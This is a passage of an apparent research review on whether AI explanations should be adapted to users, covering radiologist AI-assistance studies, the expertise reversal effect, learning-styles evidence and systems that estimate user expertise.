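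The follow-up tool, liseda-lab's *ADDEx*, keeps this design. It is a web application by Nunes, Mariana Gouveia and Pesquita, with separate saved models for each persona. The personas formerly named Elena and Leo are now modes called "Mechanistic Analyst" and "Insight-Driven Synthesist", and there is also a neutral mode with no persona. Users can take a short questionnaire or pick a mode themselves. The project's page justifies adaptation by saying that a pharmacologist and a molecular biologist look at a hypothesis differently, but profession is the kind of static user attribute that the persona study was meant to replace.

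The same page still cites the persona study as a preprint. ESWC's *Accepted Research, Resource, and In-Use Papers* (2026), the programme of a European conference on knowledge graphs and related technology, lists a paper by Nunes and Pesquita on explaining drug hypotheses, but not the persona study. No replication seems to have appeared either, though ADDEx would make one fairly easy to run because the same person can now look up the same drug in all three modes.

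## Whether experience predicts which radiologists gain from AI help

One argument for adapting explanations to how users weigh evidence is that static attributes, such as years of practice, are a poor guide to what users need. Researchers can test this in radiology by measuring doctors' accuracy with and without AI help, which is better evidence than asking which version they prefer. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) did this with 140 radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. AI help made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate, and their experience didn't predict who would benefit.

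### Reading X-rays with and without AI

Each of the 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 60 patients, out of a pool of 324. For each patient, they gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a broken rib. The 107 radiologists from companies that interpret scans remotely had AI help for 30 patients and none for the other 30. The remaining 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read all 60 patients' X-rays both with and without AI help, with two weeks between sessions. The AI gave its own probability for each finding, but no explanation.

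Yu and colleagues asked five experienced chest specialists for their probabilities and treated the average as the truth. A radiologist's absolute error is the distance from that average, and the treatment effect is how much the error falls with AI:

$$\text{treatment effect} = |p_{\text{alone}} - p_{\text{true}}| - |p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{true}}|.$$

Suppose the specialists' average rating for a finding is 95, and a radiologist gives 80 without AI and 88 with it. The error falls from 15 to 7, so the treatment effect is 8. A negative effect means the radiologist did worse with AI.

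Averaged over all 15 findings, the effects on individual radiologists ranged from −1.295 to 1.440. These effects are small partly because many of the findings are rare, and radiologists are rarely wrong when they say a rare finding is absent. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from −8.914 to 5.563. Some of this spread is due to chance, since no radiologist read X-rays from more than 60 patients. Yu and colleagues allowed for that by moving each radiologist's result towards the group average, with noisier results moved further.

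### What a perfect predictor would find

To set a benchmark for how well a predictor could do, Yu and colleagues took the 136 radiologists who had answered a background survey and split them at the median treatment effect. The upper half gained 0.472 on average and the lower half lost 0.357, a gap of 0.828 before rounding. Designers could not sort people this way in practice, because they would need to know each person's treatment effect in advance.

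The researchers then tried to predict the effect from whether a radiologist had more than six years of experience, specialised in chest radiology, or had used AI tools before. They fitted a model to half of the radiologists, used it to sort the other half into those predicted to gain less and those predicted to gain more, and then swapped the halves.

| Basis for sorting | Lower group's effect | Higher group's effect | Gap |
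|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | −0.357 | 0.472 | 0.828 |
| Experience, subspecialty and AI use | 0.091 | 0.070 | −0.021 |

The radiologists whom the model expected to gain more actually gained very slightly less. None of the three facts worked on its own either.

The formula for the gain from matching also applies here, with "AI" and "no AI" in place of the two explanations. Giving everyone AI lowers the average error by about 0.06 points. Perfect sorting, which gives AI only to the half who benefit most, lowers it by about 0.24 points, or 0.18 more. Sorting by experience adds nothing, because both experience groups did slightly better with AI.

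However, the estimates for the two experience groups are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of −0.231 to 0.413 and −0.243 to 0.383. If the two estimates are independent, the true gap could be a little over 0.4 in the expected direction, about half the gap found with the perfect predictor. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, since both groups assessed many of the same patients. So the study gives no sign that experience helps predict who benefits, but it can't rule out a moderate link.

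The gap of 0.828 might come from how radiologists weigh evidence, but Yu and colleagues didn't measure stances, and every radiologist who got AI help got it in the same form. The study shows that users differ and that common measures of expertise explain little or none of the difference, but it doesn't show that stances would predict any better. Yu and colleagues suggest looking at cognitive abilities and decision-making. Until someone finds a reliable predictor, they recommend testing each radiologist with the AI on a realistic set of cases, which a hospital could do without knowing anyone's stance.

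### Why weak readers can seem to gain most

Yu and colleagues tested whether diagnostic skill, measured by each radiologist's error without AI, predicts who gains from AI help. Radiologists with larger errors tended to gain more, but the link was not statistically significant. One reason to expect skill to be a better predictor than experience is that people who make more mistakes have more room to improve.

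It's easy to find a much stronger link by mistake. Suppose two radiologists are equally good, with a true average error of 10, and AI makes no difference to either of them. These numbers are invented:

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Error alone, first set of cases | 13 | 7 |
| Error with AI | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent gain from AI, using the first set | 3 | −3 |
| Error alone, second set of cases | 10 | 10 |
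| Apparent gain from AI, using the second set | 0 | 0 |

A was unlucky on the first set and B was lucky. A's later gain was only a return to A's normal score, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A researcher who uses the same unlucky score to measure both A's skill and A's gain will wrongly conclude that A is the weaker reader and that AI helps weaker readers.

The solution is to measure skill on the first set and the gain on the second. Luck affects the second set too, but A is as likely to have good luck there as bad, so it averages out over many radiologists. Yu and colleagues did this one patient at a time. They calculated the gain using the unassisted reading of one patient and measured skill on all the other patients the radiologist had read without AI.

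The size of the false link depends on how much luck there is. Let $u^*$ be a radiologist's true average error without AI and $e$ the part of the measured error that is due to luck. If AI helps everyone equally, the true slope between skill and gain is zero, but a regression that uses the same cases for both will give

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(u^*) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If luck accounts for 30% of the variation in measured error, each extra point of error will seem to add 0.3 points of benefit. When Yu and colleagues deliberately ran the regression without splitting the cases, they got a slope of 0.309 ($p < .001$).

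Skill may still matter after accounting for confidence. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment with all 227 available radiologists, also keeping the cases separate. Martin turned each probability into a yes or no and counted how often it agreed with the specialists. Accuracy rose only from 90.09% to 90.61% with AI. On its own, lower skill narrowly missed significance as a predictor of larger gains ($p = .052$).

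Martin then added calibration, meaning how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time but 95% confident on average is off by 5 points. With both measures in the model, lower skill ($p = .005$) and better calibration ($p = .026$) were each associated with larger gains, and the link with skill doubled. The coefficients imply that more accurate radiologists tended to be better calibrated, so the model without calibration understated the link between skill and gains.

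This result is suggestive but fragile. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, both links were in the same direction but neither was significant, and two other ways of scoring calibration gave $p$-values of .121 and .238. Calibration measures how well people know their own accuracy. It is closer to a stance than years of practice are, but it isn't one, because two equally well-calibrated radiologists could disagree about whether a mechanism or a track record is the better reason to accept a prediction.

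### Fractures and other scans

Many doctors would expect experience to matter more than this. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) gives the usual view that trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists gain the most from AI. The best support for this view comes from *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 17 studies. Doctors found 87% of fractures with AI and 73% without it, and raised no more false alarms. AI increased the share found by 21 percentage points for junior doctors (95% confidence interval 14 to 28) and by 10 points for senior doctors (−2 to 23).

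Zhang and colleagues report that junior radiologists gain significantly more from AI help than seniors do. But if the estimates for the two groups are independent, the published intervals give $z \approx 1.5$ and $p \approx .13$ for the difference, so the evidence that juniors gain more is weaker than reported.

They also tested whether seniority predicts how accurate doctors are when they have AI. Seniority wasn't significant alone ($p = .165$), but it was after they adjusted for whether the studies used X-rays or more detailed CT and MRI scans ($p = .005$). This would happen if juniors read the detailed scans more often, since those are easier to read and would hide some of their disadvantage. These figures compare the accuracy that juniors and seniors reach with AI, while Yu and colleagues' result is about how much AI improves accuracy. The two studies agree about accuracy with AI, because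 the better radiologists in the X-ray experiment were still better when they had it.

The results of the fracture studies and the X-ray experiment could both be right. The juniors in the fracture studies included interns and emergency doctors, while everyone in the X-ray experiment was already a radiologist. Experience may predict differences in gains between beginners and specialists, but not among specialists. Fracture software also often marks the suspicious spot on the image, which may help a beginner more than a probability alone would. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the juniors' larger gains, since the researchers grouped doctors by training and not by their scores.

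Results for other scans are mixed:

- In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, AI increased the share of cancers found by 4.7 points for junior residents, 8.7 for senior residents and 2.0 for consultants. The consultants' gain was not significant.
- *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis of early allograft dysfunction* (2025) had six radiologists use ultrasound and clinical data to judge whether a transplanted organ was failing. The senior ones gained more.
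- *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2026) gives gains of 17.4 points for juniors and 11 for seniors, but warns against comparing them. Only one study covered seniors, and studies defined "junior" differently.
- *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), a review, found several papers in which less experienced readers gained more, though many of the groups contained a single reader.

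Even if juniors gain more, that isn't a crossover interaction as long as AI helps seniors too. Years on the job are also only a rough proxy for what someone knows about a task, so adapting to prior knowledge could work where adapting to seniority doesn't.

### Relying on AI and benefiting from it

Experience may predict how much people rely on AI better than it predicts how much they gain from it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with AI. Those with more experience relied on the AI less. This doesn't show whether they also benefited less, because people who rely less on the AI avoid some of its mistakes but also miss some of its good advice.

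In the X-ray experiment, the effect of the AI's advice depended heavily on its accuracy. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the truth, as it was in 176,130 readings, it reduced radiologists' errors by an average of 0.679 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, as it was in only 371 readings, it increased their errors by an average of 16.845 points. Yu and colleagues used the AI's real predictions instead of assigning mistakes at random, so some of the harm may have come from patients who were difficult for both the AI and the radiologists to assess. Still, the radiologists clearly didn't always notice when the AI was wrong.

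Radiologists differ a lot in how often they accept AI advice in everyday practice. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a US health system who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. When the AI detected a clot, it showed an alert with a heat map of the suspicious area. Some radiologists rejected half of these alerts while others accepted nearly all of them, and large differences remained after five years. Radiologists' experience had no clear relationship with how often they agreed with the AI.

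We would expect such lasting differences if radiologists had stances, but acceptance rates measure stances poorly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also tracked how often radiologists moved the mouse over an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8% of alerts and those who did it for about 45% both agreed with the AI 81% of the time when it reported a clot, while those in between agreed 91% of the time. The researchers suggest that the least engaged radiologists were bypassing the AI and the most engaged were checking it carefully. If so, a system that inferred stances from acceptance rates would put these opposite habits in the same category.

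How people judge the evidence in a particular case also matters. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with a language model's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians said whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

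When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed supportive, and 34.0% of the time if none did. But when the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians overrelied on the model in 15 of 23 cases with a citation that seemed supportive, and in 2 of 25 cases without one.

Physicians rated the citations after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because they already leaned towards that answer. Each rating also concerns a single passage, so it doesn't measure a physician's stance. But every physician rated citations for 16 questions, so Chanda and colleagues could check whether some physicians were consistently easier to convince than others. That would be closer to measuring a stance than anything in the X-ray experiment.

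### When the AI also explains itself

Yu and colleagues suggest that explanations might help radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. There is less evidence about who benefits from explanations, and it conflicts. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose users had different levels of knowledge and experience. Only nine papers analysed whether experience mattered, and the four that examined performance had conflicting results. In one of them, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance most among the most experienced people and reduced it most among the least experienced. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues found instead that less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant.

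Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured the effect of explanations separately from that of predictions. Ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, used ultrasound images of the fetus's head to estimate how far along a pregnancy was, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heat maps and pointed out parts of the image that looked like parts of the model's training images. The average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the estimate and 14.3 with the explanation as well, but the last improvement was not significant.

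Individual clinicians' results varied much more, from an improvement of 7.1 days with explanations to a decline of 4.6 days. Neither clinical experience nor earlier opinions about AI predicted who would improve. But with only ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a moderate predictor. The explanations also always came last, so their effect can't be separated from that of practice, and some people would have done worse in the last round just by chance.

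One clinician, who improved by 7.1 days with the explanations, said that seeing where the model was looking increased their trust and understanding. Another, who did 0.4 days worse with the explanations, felt that proof of the model's accuracy was all the explanation they needed. But the clinician whose performance worsened most with the explanations, by 4.6 days, had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion, so being curious about how a model works doesn't guarantee that seeing it will help.

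Nicolson and colleagues doubt that differences like these call for personalisation. None of the clinicians had used heat maps to analyse images before, and sonographers normally estimate the length of a pregnancy by measuring the fetus. An explanation based on familiar measurements might help nearly all of them, which would make it unnecessary to sort them into groups. The researchers couldn't check this because they tested only one kind of explanation.

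## Fitting explanations to what people already know

Years of experience didn't predict which radiologists would gain from AI help, but experience is only a rough guide to what someone knows. Education researchers have looked more closely at what learners already know about a topic. They have found good evidence that people need different explanations depending on what they know, which supports the approach that adapting to stances is supposed to replace.

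### How help can become a hindrance

Suppose an AI system explains that fenofibrate may treat coronary artery disease because it binds PPARα. A first-year medical student needs a sentence on what PPARα does, another on how fats build up in arteries, and perhaps a labelled diagram. A pharmacologist already knows this, and the extra sentences distract from the one fact that might be new. This is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders people who know more. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reports that researchers have studied such patterns intensively since the mid-1990s.

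The usual explanation involves working memory, the small store that holds information while people think about it. Each unfamiliar fact takes up room there. With practice, people combine related facts into a schema, a structure in long-term memory that they can use as a single item. This can leave advanced learners with more room for the hard parts of a task, according to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. Beginners who lack the right schema may fall back on trial and error, which takes up a lot of room.

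So the student needs someone to organise the material for her. The pharmacologist already has a schema that organises it, but he still has to read the guidance and fit it together with what he knows, which uses working memory without helping him. Motivation may matter too. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* suggests that support makes beginners feel competent but can make experts feel less free.

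In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod published a meta-analysis of 60 studies, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning and the Brain, people with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support than with little support ($d = 0.505$), and the effect was reversed for people with a lot of prior knowledge ($d = -0.428$). Here $d$ is the difference between the average scores in standard deviations. The change of sign meets the crossover test, at least in the averages.

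We can use these figures to estimate roughly what sorting people is worth. Suppose half of the learners know little and half know a lot. Compared with giving everyone little support, matching raises the average score by $0.505/2$, because only the beginners' teaching changes. Giving everyone a lot of support raises it by just $(0.505 - 0.428)/2$, because the advanced learners' losses nearly cancel out the beginners' gains. The gain from matching is the difference:

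$$\frac{0.505}{2} - \frac{0.505 - 0.428}{2} = \frac{0.428}{2} \approx 0.21.$$

That would move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But if a pretest misclassified a quarter of each group, the gain would fall to about 0.10 standard deviations.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. This is mildly encouraging for AI explanations, since many of their readers are adults dealing with technical material. However, these studies measured learning, and a doctor usually reads an AI explanation to make a decision.

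The measure of knowledge has to be fairly specific. Pashler and colleagues found mixed results in older experiments that mostly sorted students by broader abilities. In one, by Cramer, Post and Behr (1989), fourth graders learned about fractions either from a teacher who led them through each example or by working at their own pace. On the harder problems, weaker students did better with the teacher-led lessons and stronger students at their own pace. But Janicki and Peterson (1981) also taught 117 pupils fractions with more or less structure, and found no interaction with ability.

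Callender and McDaniel (2007) had more success with a narrower measure, how well people build a coherent picture from what they read. Adding questions to a psychology chapter helped people who did this poorly learn the material the questions covered. People who did it well did not benefit from the questions and learned the rest of the chapter better without them.

In another meta-analysis, *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues analysed 8,776 effect sizes and found that prior knowledge hardly predicts how much people gain from instruction (the average correlation was −0.059). This need not contradict the findings above, because the correlations varied widely, and we would expect an average near zero if some lessons suit beginners and others suit advanced learners. So knowing how much someone knows is only useful if we also know how much support the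 lesson gives.

### Learning styles as a warning

The theory of learning styles also says that different people need different teaching, but the evidence for it is much worse. Pashler and colleagues (2008) found almost no sign of the crossover they required. In *Is it really a neuromyth?*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) collected 21 studies, with 1,712 participants, that compared teaching matched to people's styles with unmatched teaching. Matching did raise scores, by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. The comparable figure for prior knowledge is about 0.47, the average of 0.505 and 0.428.

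However, a positive average doesn't show that sorting is useful. In one of the 21 studies (Ge, 2021), 140 college students learned grammar online from either narration or on-screen text. The "visual" students scored 1.20 standard deviations higher with text, and the "auditory" students also scored 0.74 higher with text. Averaging the benefit of matching for the first group with the harm for the second gives $(1.20 - 0.74)/2 = 0.23$ in favour of matching, even though the best policy was to give everyone text.

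Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger therefore also counted crossovers. They found them in 11 of 42 learning measures (26%) and in 3 of 12 further studies that didn't report enough statistics for the main analysis. Even this may overstate how common real crossovers are, because 26% is about what we'd expect from luck alone. In the main analysis, a measure counted as a crossover if matched teaching came out ahead by any amount in at least two style groups. If neither style nor teaching method made any difference, matched teaching would come out ahead half the time in any one group and a quarter of the time in both of two groups.

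This is only a rough benchmark, because several of the measures came from the same study and some of the differences were large. The overall average is also harder to attribute to chance. But only five of the 21 studies met Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's quality standards, and the others often failed because they didn't report how reliable their tests were. The two researchers concluded that the benefits were too small and too infrequent to justify widespread use. Dividing a lesson into parts that students take at their own speed has about the same average effect and doesn't require anyone to sort the students.

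Stances could easily turn out like learning styles. Both are appealing theories about types of people, and so far the main evidence for adapting to stances is that people prefer the adapted versions. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger also describe an experiment that should worry anyone who uses a questionnaire to tell users their type. Researchers falsely told students that a test had shown them to be visual or verbal learners. The students did better with materials that matched the style they were told they had, and their real test results made no difference.

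The same thing could happen with ADDEx, the web tool based on the drug study. One of its modes is called "Mechanistic Analyst", and a pharmacologist who has just learned that she is one may read a mechanistic explanation more carefully because of the label. Researchers could check this by giving some users a random label.

Another problem is that some people don't clearly belong to one style. In 85% of the learning-styles studies, researchers left out some participants for this reason. One study selected 42 of 223 students. A working system has to give everybody an explanation, including the people a study would drop, and matching probably helps them less.

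Still, stances have a more plausible way to affect people's decisions than learning styles do. Narration and on-screen text can present the same facts, so a student who gets the "wrong" format has everything needed for the test. But a mechanism and an error rate are different facts, so if the second pharmacologist gets only the mechanism, he can't work out how often the system is wrong.

A sceptic could answer that the system should show everyone both kinds of evidence, much as Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger recommend teaching with words and pictures together. Whether that would work depends on how much the extra material burdens readers. Expertise reversal shows that surplus explanation can do harm, but there the surplus is something the reader already knows. Readers may find it easier to skip a kind of evidence they don't care about. If so, showing both would add little burden, and there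 would be little reason to measure stances.

Pashler and colleagues also warned against concluding that every version of learning styles had failed, since many had never been properly tested. Their review includes two traits that are closer to stances than a preference for pictures is, and the results for the two differ. Cook and colleagues (2009) tested 123 medical residents on the idea that "sensing" learners should see a clinical problem before the relevant facts, while "intuitive" learners should see the facts first. They found no support for it.

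The other trait is locus of control, the degree to which people believe their successes and failures depend on their own actions. In several experiments, students who believed this more strongly did better with less guidance, while the others did better with more. Pashler and colleagues call the evidence modest, and some of the results were only marginally significant. Still, the experiments suggest that something other than knowledge or ability can affect which teaching works best, although a belief about one's own success is quite different from a standard for judging evidence.

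### The same robots through different eyes

What people know also affects how they interpret an explanation, and knowing more doesn't always improve their interpretation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who had no background in programming or AI. The two groups were similar in age and education. Participants imagined that they were stuck on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food.

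The robots made identical moves, so only their explanations differed. The first gave reasons in ordinary English. The second only announced each move, as in "I will move right." The third displayed unlabeled Q-values, which are the system's numerical estimates of how useful each possible action would be. Someone who knew what the numbers meant could see which action the system rated highest, but not why.

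Participants ranked the robots on understandability, intelligence, friendliness, their confidence in each robot, and whether they would give it a second chance after a failure. The robot that gave reasons came first overall, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in their rankings of it. But people without an AI background had about twice the odds of giving a higher ranking to the robot that announced its moves, and the AI students had about twice the odds of doing so for the robot with the numbers.

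Giving reasons was the best choice for both groups, or at least no worse than the alternatives, so this isn't a crossover. Among people without an AI background, it was significantly better than announcing moves only on friendliness. Ehsan and colleagues also measured only perceptions. Participants did not have to predict what a robot would do or decide whether to rely on it.

The reasons participants gave are more worrying than the rankings. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but still rated the robot that produced the numbers as more intelligent. Some believed they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, although the numbers contained little that would help. People without an AI background were often impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to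 be intelligent."

In this study, giving technical explanations to people with technical training would have encouraged the AI students' misplaced faith in numbers, though a designer might reasonably have chosen that approach. Both groups liked the first robot's reasons best, but these were probably not the most faithful explanation. A language system produced them by imitating how a person might explain the moves, so they were plausible but not necessarily faithful. The Q-values were closer to what the robot had actually used to choose its moves.

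### Writing for a chosen level

Adapting to what users know also requires explanations at the right level, and a language model is the obvious way to produce many of them. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" GPT-4 answered 400 of these for three kinds of reader, with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. Three people then judged which level each explanation suited, without knowing the intended level.

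The majority judgment matched the intended level only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers also searched the web themselves for explanations of 40 of the questions at each level, using sources such as research papers and a forum for simple explanations, and these matched 79% of the time. GPT-4's explanations for graduates were longer and used rarer words than those for children, but people judged most explanations at every level to be suitable for high school.

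These figures come from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Joshi and colleagues gave only a simple instruction without examples. Their readability measurements on other models had similar results, but those models were small. These results don't show that the strongest models of 2026 have the same difficulty.

A second experiment by Joshi and colleagues suggests that better writing won't be enough to fit explanations to what people already know. People with different levels of education read explanations and said whether they had learned something new that connected with what they already knew. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that the earlier judges had placed at the intended level. Even so, among people with graduate degrees in physics, the graduate-level explanation taught something both new and connected to what they knew for only 19% of the questions.

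The questions were fairly general, so the physicists may have known many of the answers already. But that illustrates the weakness of using education to estimate knowledge. A physicist may need no explanation of why the sky is blue and a very basic one of why countries have flags. To choose the right level of explanation, a system would have to know what the physicist knows about each topic.

Asking a model to write for a particular education level can also change the kind of explanation it gives. Joshi and colleagues distinguished mechanistic explanations, which describe how something happens, from explanations of what it is for. By their automated count, 55% of GPT-4's explanations for elementary school readers were mechanistic, compared with 64% for graduates. The shift is small, but a stance-based designer would want to choose the kind of explanation separately from the reader's level,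 because a beginner may care a great deal about mechanisms and just need simpler words for them.

### Working out what a user knows

Some systems from 2026 try to estimate a person's knowledge separately for each question. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) combines the wording of a question with how the person typed it. For each word, it records how long the user held down the keys, how long the gaps between keys were, how much these times varied, and how often the user pressed backspace. Someone who often writes about a subject will probably type its technical terms quickly and evenly.

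The study had 40 participants with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business. They worked on one task in each field and asked a chatbot 1,270 questions, rating their own expertise for every question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The system's estimates were off by an average of 0.398 points, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method the researchers tried.

That comparison makes the task look harder than it was. Participants called themselves novices for 651 of the 1,270 questions. If we score the whole dataset with the guess "novice" every time, the average error is

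$$\frac{245 \times 1 + 209 \times 2 + 120 \times 3 + 45 \times 4}{1270} \approx 0.95,$$

which already beats the earlier methods. An error of 0.398 is still much better than this, but typing accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Using the wording alone, the system was off by 0.488. It also had ten earlier questions from the same person, along with that person's own ratings, and it did worse when the examples came from other people.

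How people type can help a system judge their expertise when their wording is misleading. One participant asked the chatbot to "tell me everything" it knew about two methods of scheduling tasks on a computer. From the words alone, the system classified this person as a novice who wanted an overview. But the participant typed the technical terms fluently, which suggested an expert and matched their own rating of their expertise. However, people also type slowly when they are tired, have an unfamiliar keyboard or have a motor impairment, and many won't want a chatbot to record their keystrokes.

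In a test of whether adapting to expertise helps, 16 returning participants rated three answers to each of their earlier questions. One answer was not adapted to their expertise, one was adapted to their own rating of it, and one was adapted to the system's estimate. The table gives average satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Self-rated expertise | Questions | Not adapted | Adapted to own rating | Adapted to estimate |
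|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, participants liked both kinds of adapted answer significantly better than the unadapted one, and the two kinds didn't differ significantly. Park and colleagues didn't show anyone an answer meant for a different level, so they can't rule out that the adapted answers were better for everybody. But the table gives some evidence that matching answers to the user's level mattered. Adapting to people's own ratings made almost no difference for intermediate users and a larger difference for users at both ends of the scale. This would make sense if unadapted answers are already written for intermediate users, as Joshi and colleagues found with GPT-4.

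However, the numbers for experts come from only 25 questions, and satisfaction measures which explanations people prefer. Participants in the original study took a quiz after each task, but they had seen both an adapted and an unadapted answer to each question, so their scores can't show which kind taught them more.

A system could also ask users about their expertise. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, first checked whether a model could judge expertise from a single question. They gave GPT-4o exam questions as if users had sent them and had it judge each sender's expertise five times. They measured the consistency of its judgments with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With a simple prompt, kappa was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on the other.

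On the second set, it also answered "unknown" 83% of the time. That was arguably the right answer, because the questions came from a test and had no real sender. Anyone can paste in a question full of jargon. Park and colleagues got good results from wording partly because their system already had the same person's ratings of ten other questions.

Cao and Huang built a system called PASSING that asks users questions before it answers. It asked an average of 1.2 questions and made estimates of users' expertise nearly three times as accurate. It learned what to ask and how to ask it by practising on users simulated by a language model. For each practice question, the researchers mapped the knowledge needed to answer it and hid more of the map from simulated novices than from simulated experts. They also had some simulated users refuse questions that were badly worded or too demanding. This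 training method is clever, but real beginners have mistaken beliefs as well as gaps in their knowledge, and they may not know which beliefs are mistaken.

COMPASS, the system in *Mind the Prompt*, adapts explanations to more than what users know. It starts from a user profile, such as AI expert, and adds estimates of the user's attention and understanding. It can't observe these directly, so it assigns probabilities to them and updates the probabilities from the user's reactions. It then chooses the tone, format and amount of detail that it expects to work best. For example, a roboticist could get a shorter explanation at the end of a long shift than at the start. *Mind the Prompt* describes its evaluation, which used 72 explanations and 32 participants, as a basis for a longer study.

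All this weakens one argument for adapting to stances. Nunes and colleagues class expertise as a static attribute, but it is static only if a system measures it just once. Park and colleagues' participants changed their ratings of their own expertise within a session, raising them as they became familiar with a topic and lowering them when they met something unexpected. A system that re-estimates expertise with every question is less static than one that relies on a single stance questionnaire given at the start.

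But measuring expertise more closely doesn't make stances unnecessary, and it could even hide them. PASSING's description of a user includes which kinds of information the person relies on, such as abstract rules or past experience, and whether the person decides step by step or by intuition. These sound a lot like parts of a stance, but PASSING uses them as signs of expertise because it draws on a theory in which people move from rules to intuition as they become more expert. It might therefore wrongly rate the pharmacologist who reasons through each step as less expert than the one who goes by past results.

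## Fitting explanations to habits of thinking in a tutoring program and a comment filter

A person's epistemic stance should last even as their knowledge changes. Personality is the closest thing to a stance that researchers have tested at any length. Two personality traits seemed to affect how much students in a tutoring program read explanations and how much they learned, but personality predicted very little in a filter for toxic comments.

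### Two traits that resemble stances

Need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, is the trait that comes up most often in research on AI explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured it by asking people how well six statements described them, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun". Like a stance, it is fairly stable and affects how people handle information in many situations. But it doesn't include which evidence they want to think about, so both of our pharmacologists could get the top score.

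Conscientiousness, which covers self-control, planning and carrying tasks through, is further from a stance. It might affect whether a pharmacologist finishes checking a prediction, but not what would convince her that it was right.

### A program that explains its hints

In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) studied a program that teaches students AC-3, an algorithm used to solve constraint satisfaction problems, in which several choices have to fit together. For example, if meetings A and B can each start at 1, 2 or 3 o'clock and A must come before B, then A can't start at 3 and B can't start at 1. AC-3 keeps ruling out options in this way.

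The program compares a student's actions with those of earlier students who learned a lot or a little. If it predicts that the student will learn little, it gives a hint, such as to use the Reset button less. The student can then click to see why, opening the first of six pages of explanation. One page shows the arithmetic, using an example in which the student's actions match rules with a total weight of 432 out of 1,383, for a "lower learning" score of 0.313.

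These explanations are fairly faithful to the program, although Conati and colleagues left out some of its workings to keep the text readable. They explain the hint, not AC-3, so if they help someone learn the algorithm, they probably do it by persuading that person to follow the hint.

The study had 72 students, but 25 did so well that the program never gave them a hint. Of the rest, 30 could open explanations and 17 got hints without explanations. Of the 30, 24 opened at least one explanation. They looked at explanations for between under a second and 140 seconds per hint, and those with a higher need for cognition spent longer on them ($p = .008$).

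The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved between a test before the session and one after it:

$$\text{learning gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score before}}.$$

Students who opened explanations gained 0.49 on average and students without explanations gained 0.45, a difference that was not significant. But conscientiousness changed the effect ($p = .035$). Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations, and more conscientious students without them. If this crossover interaction is real, some students would learn less if everyone were given explanations.

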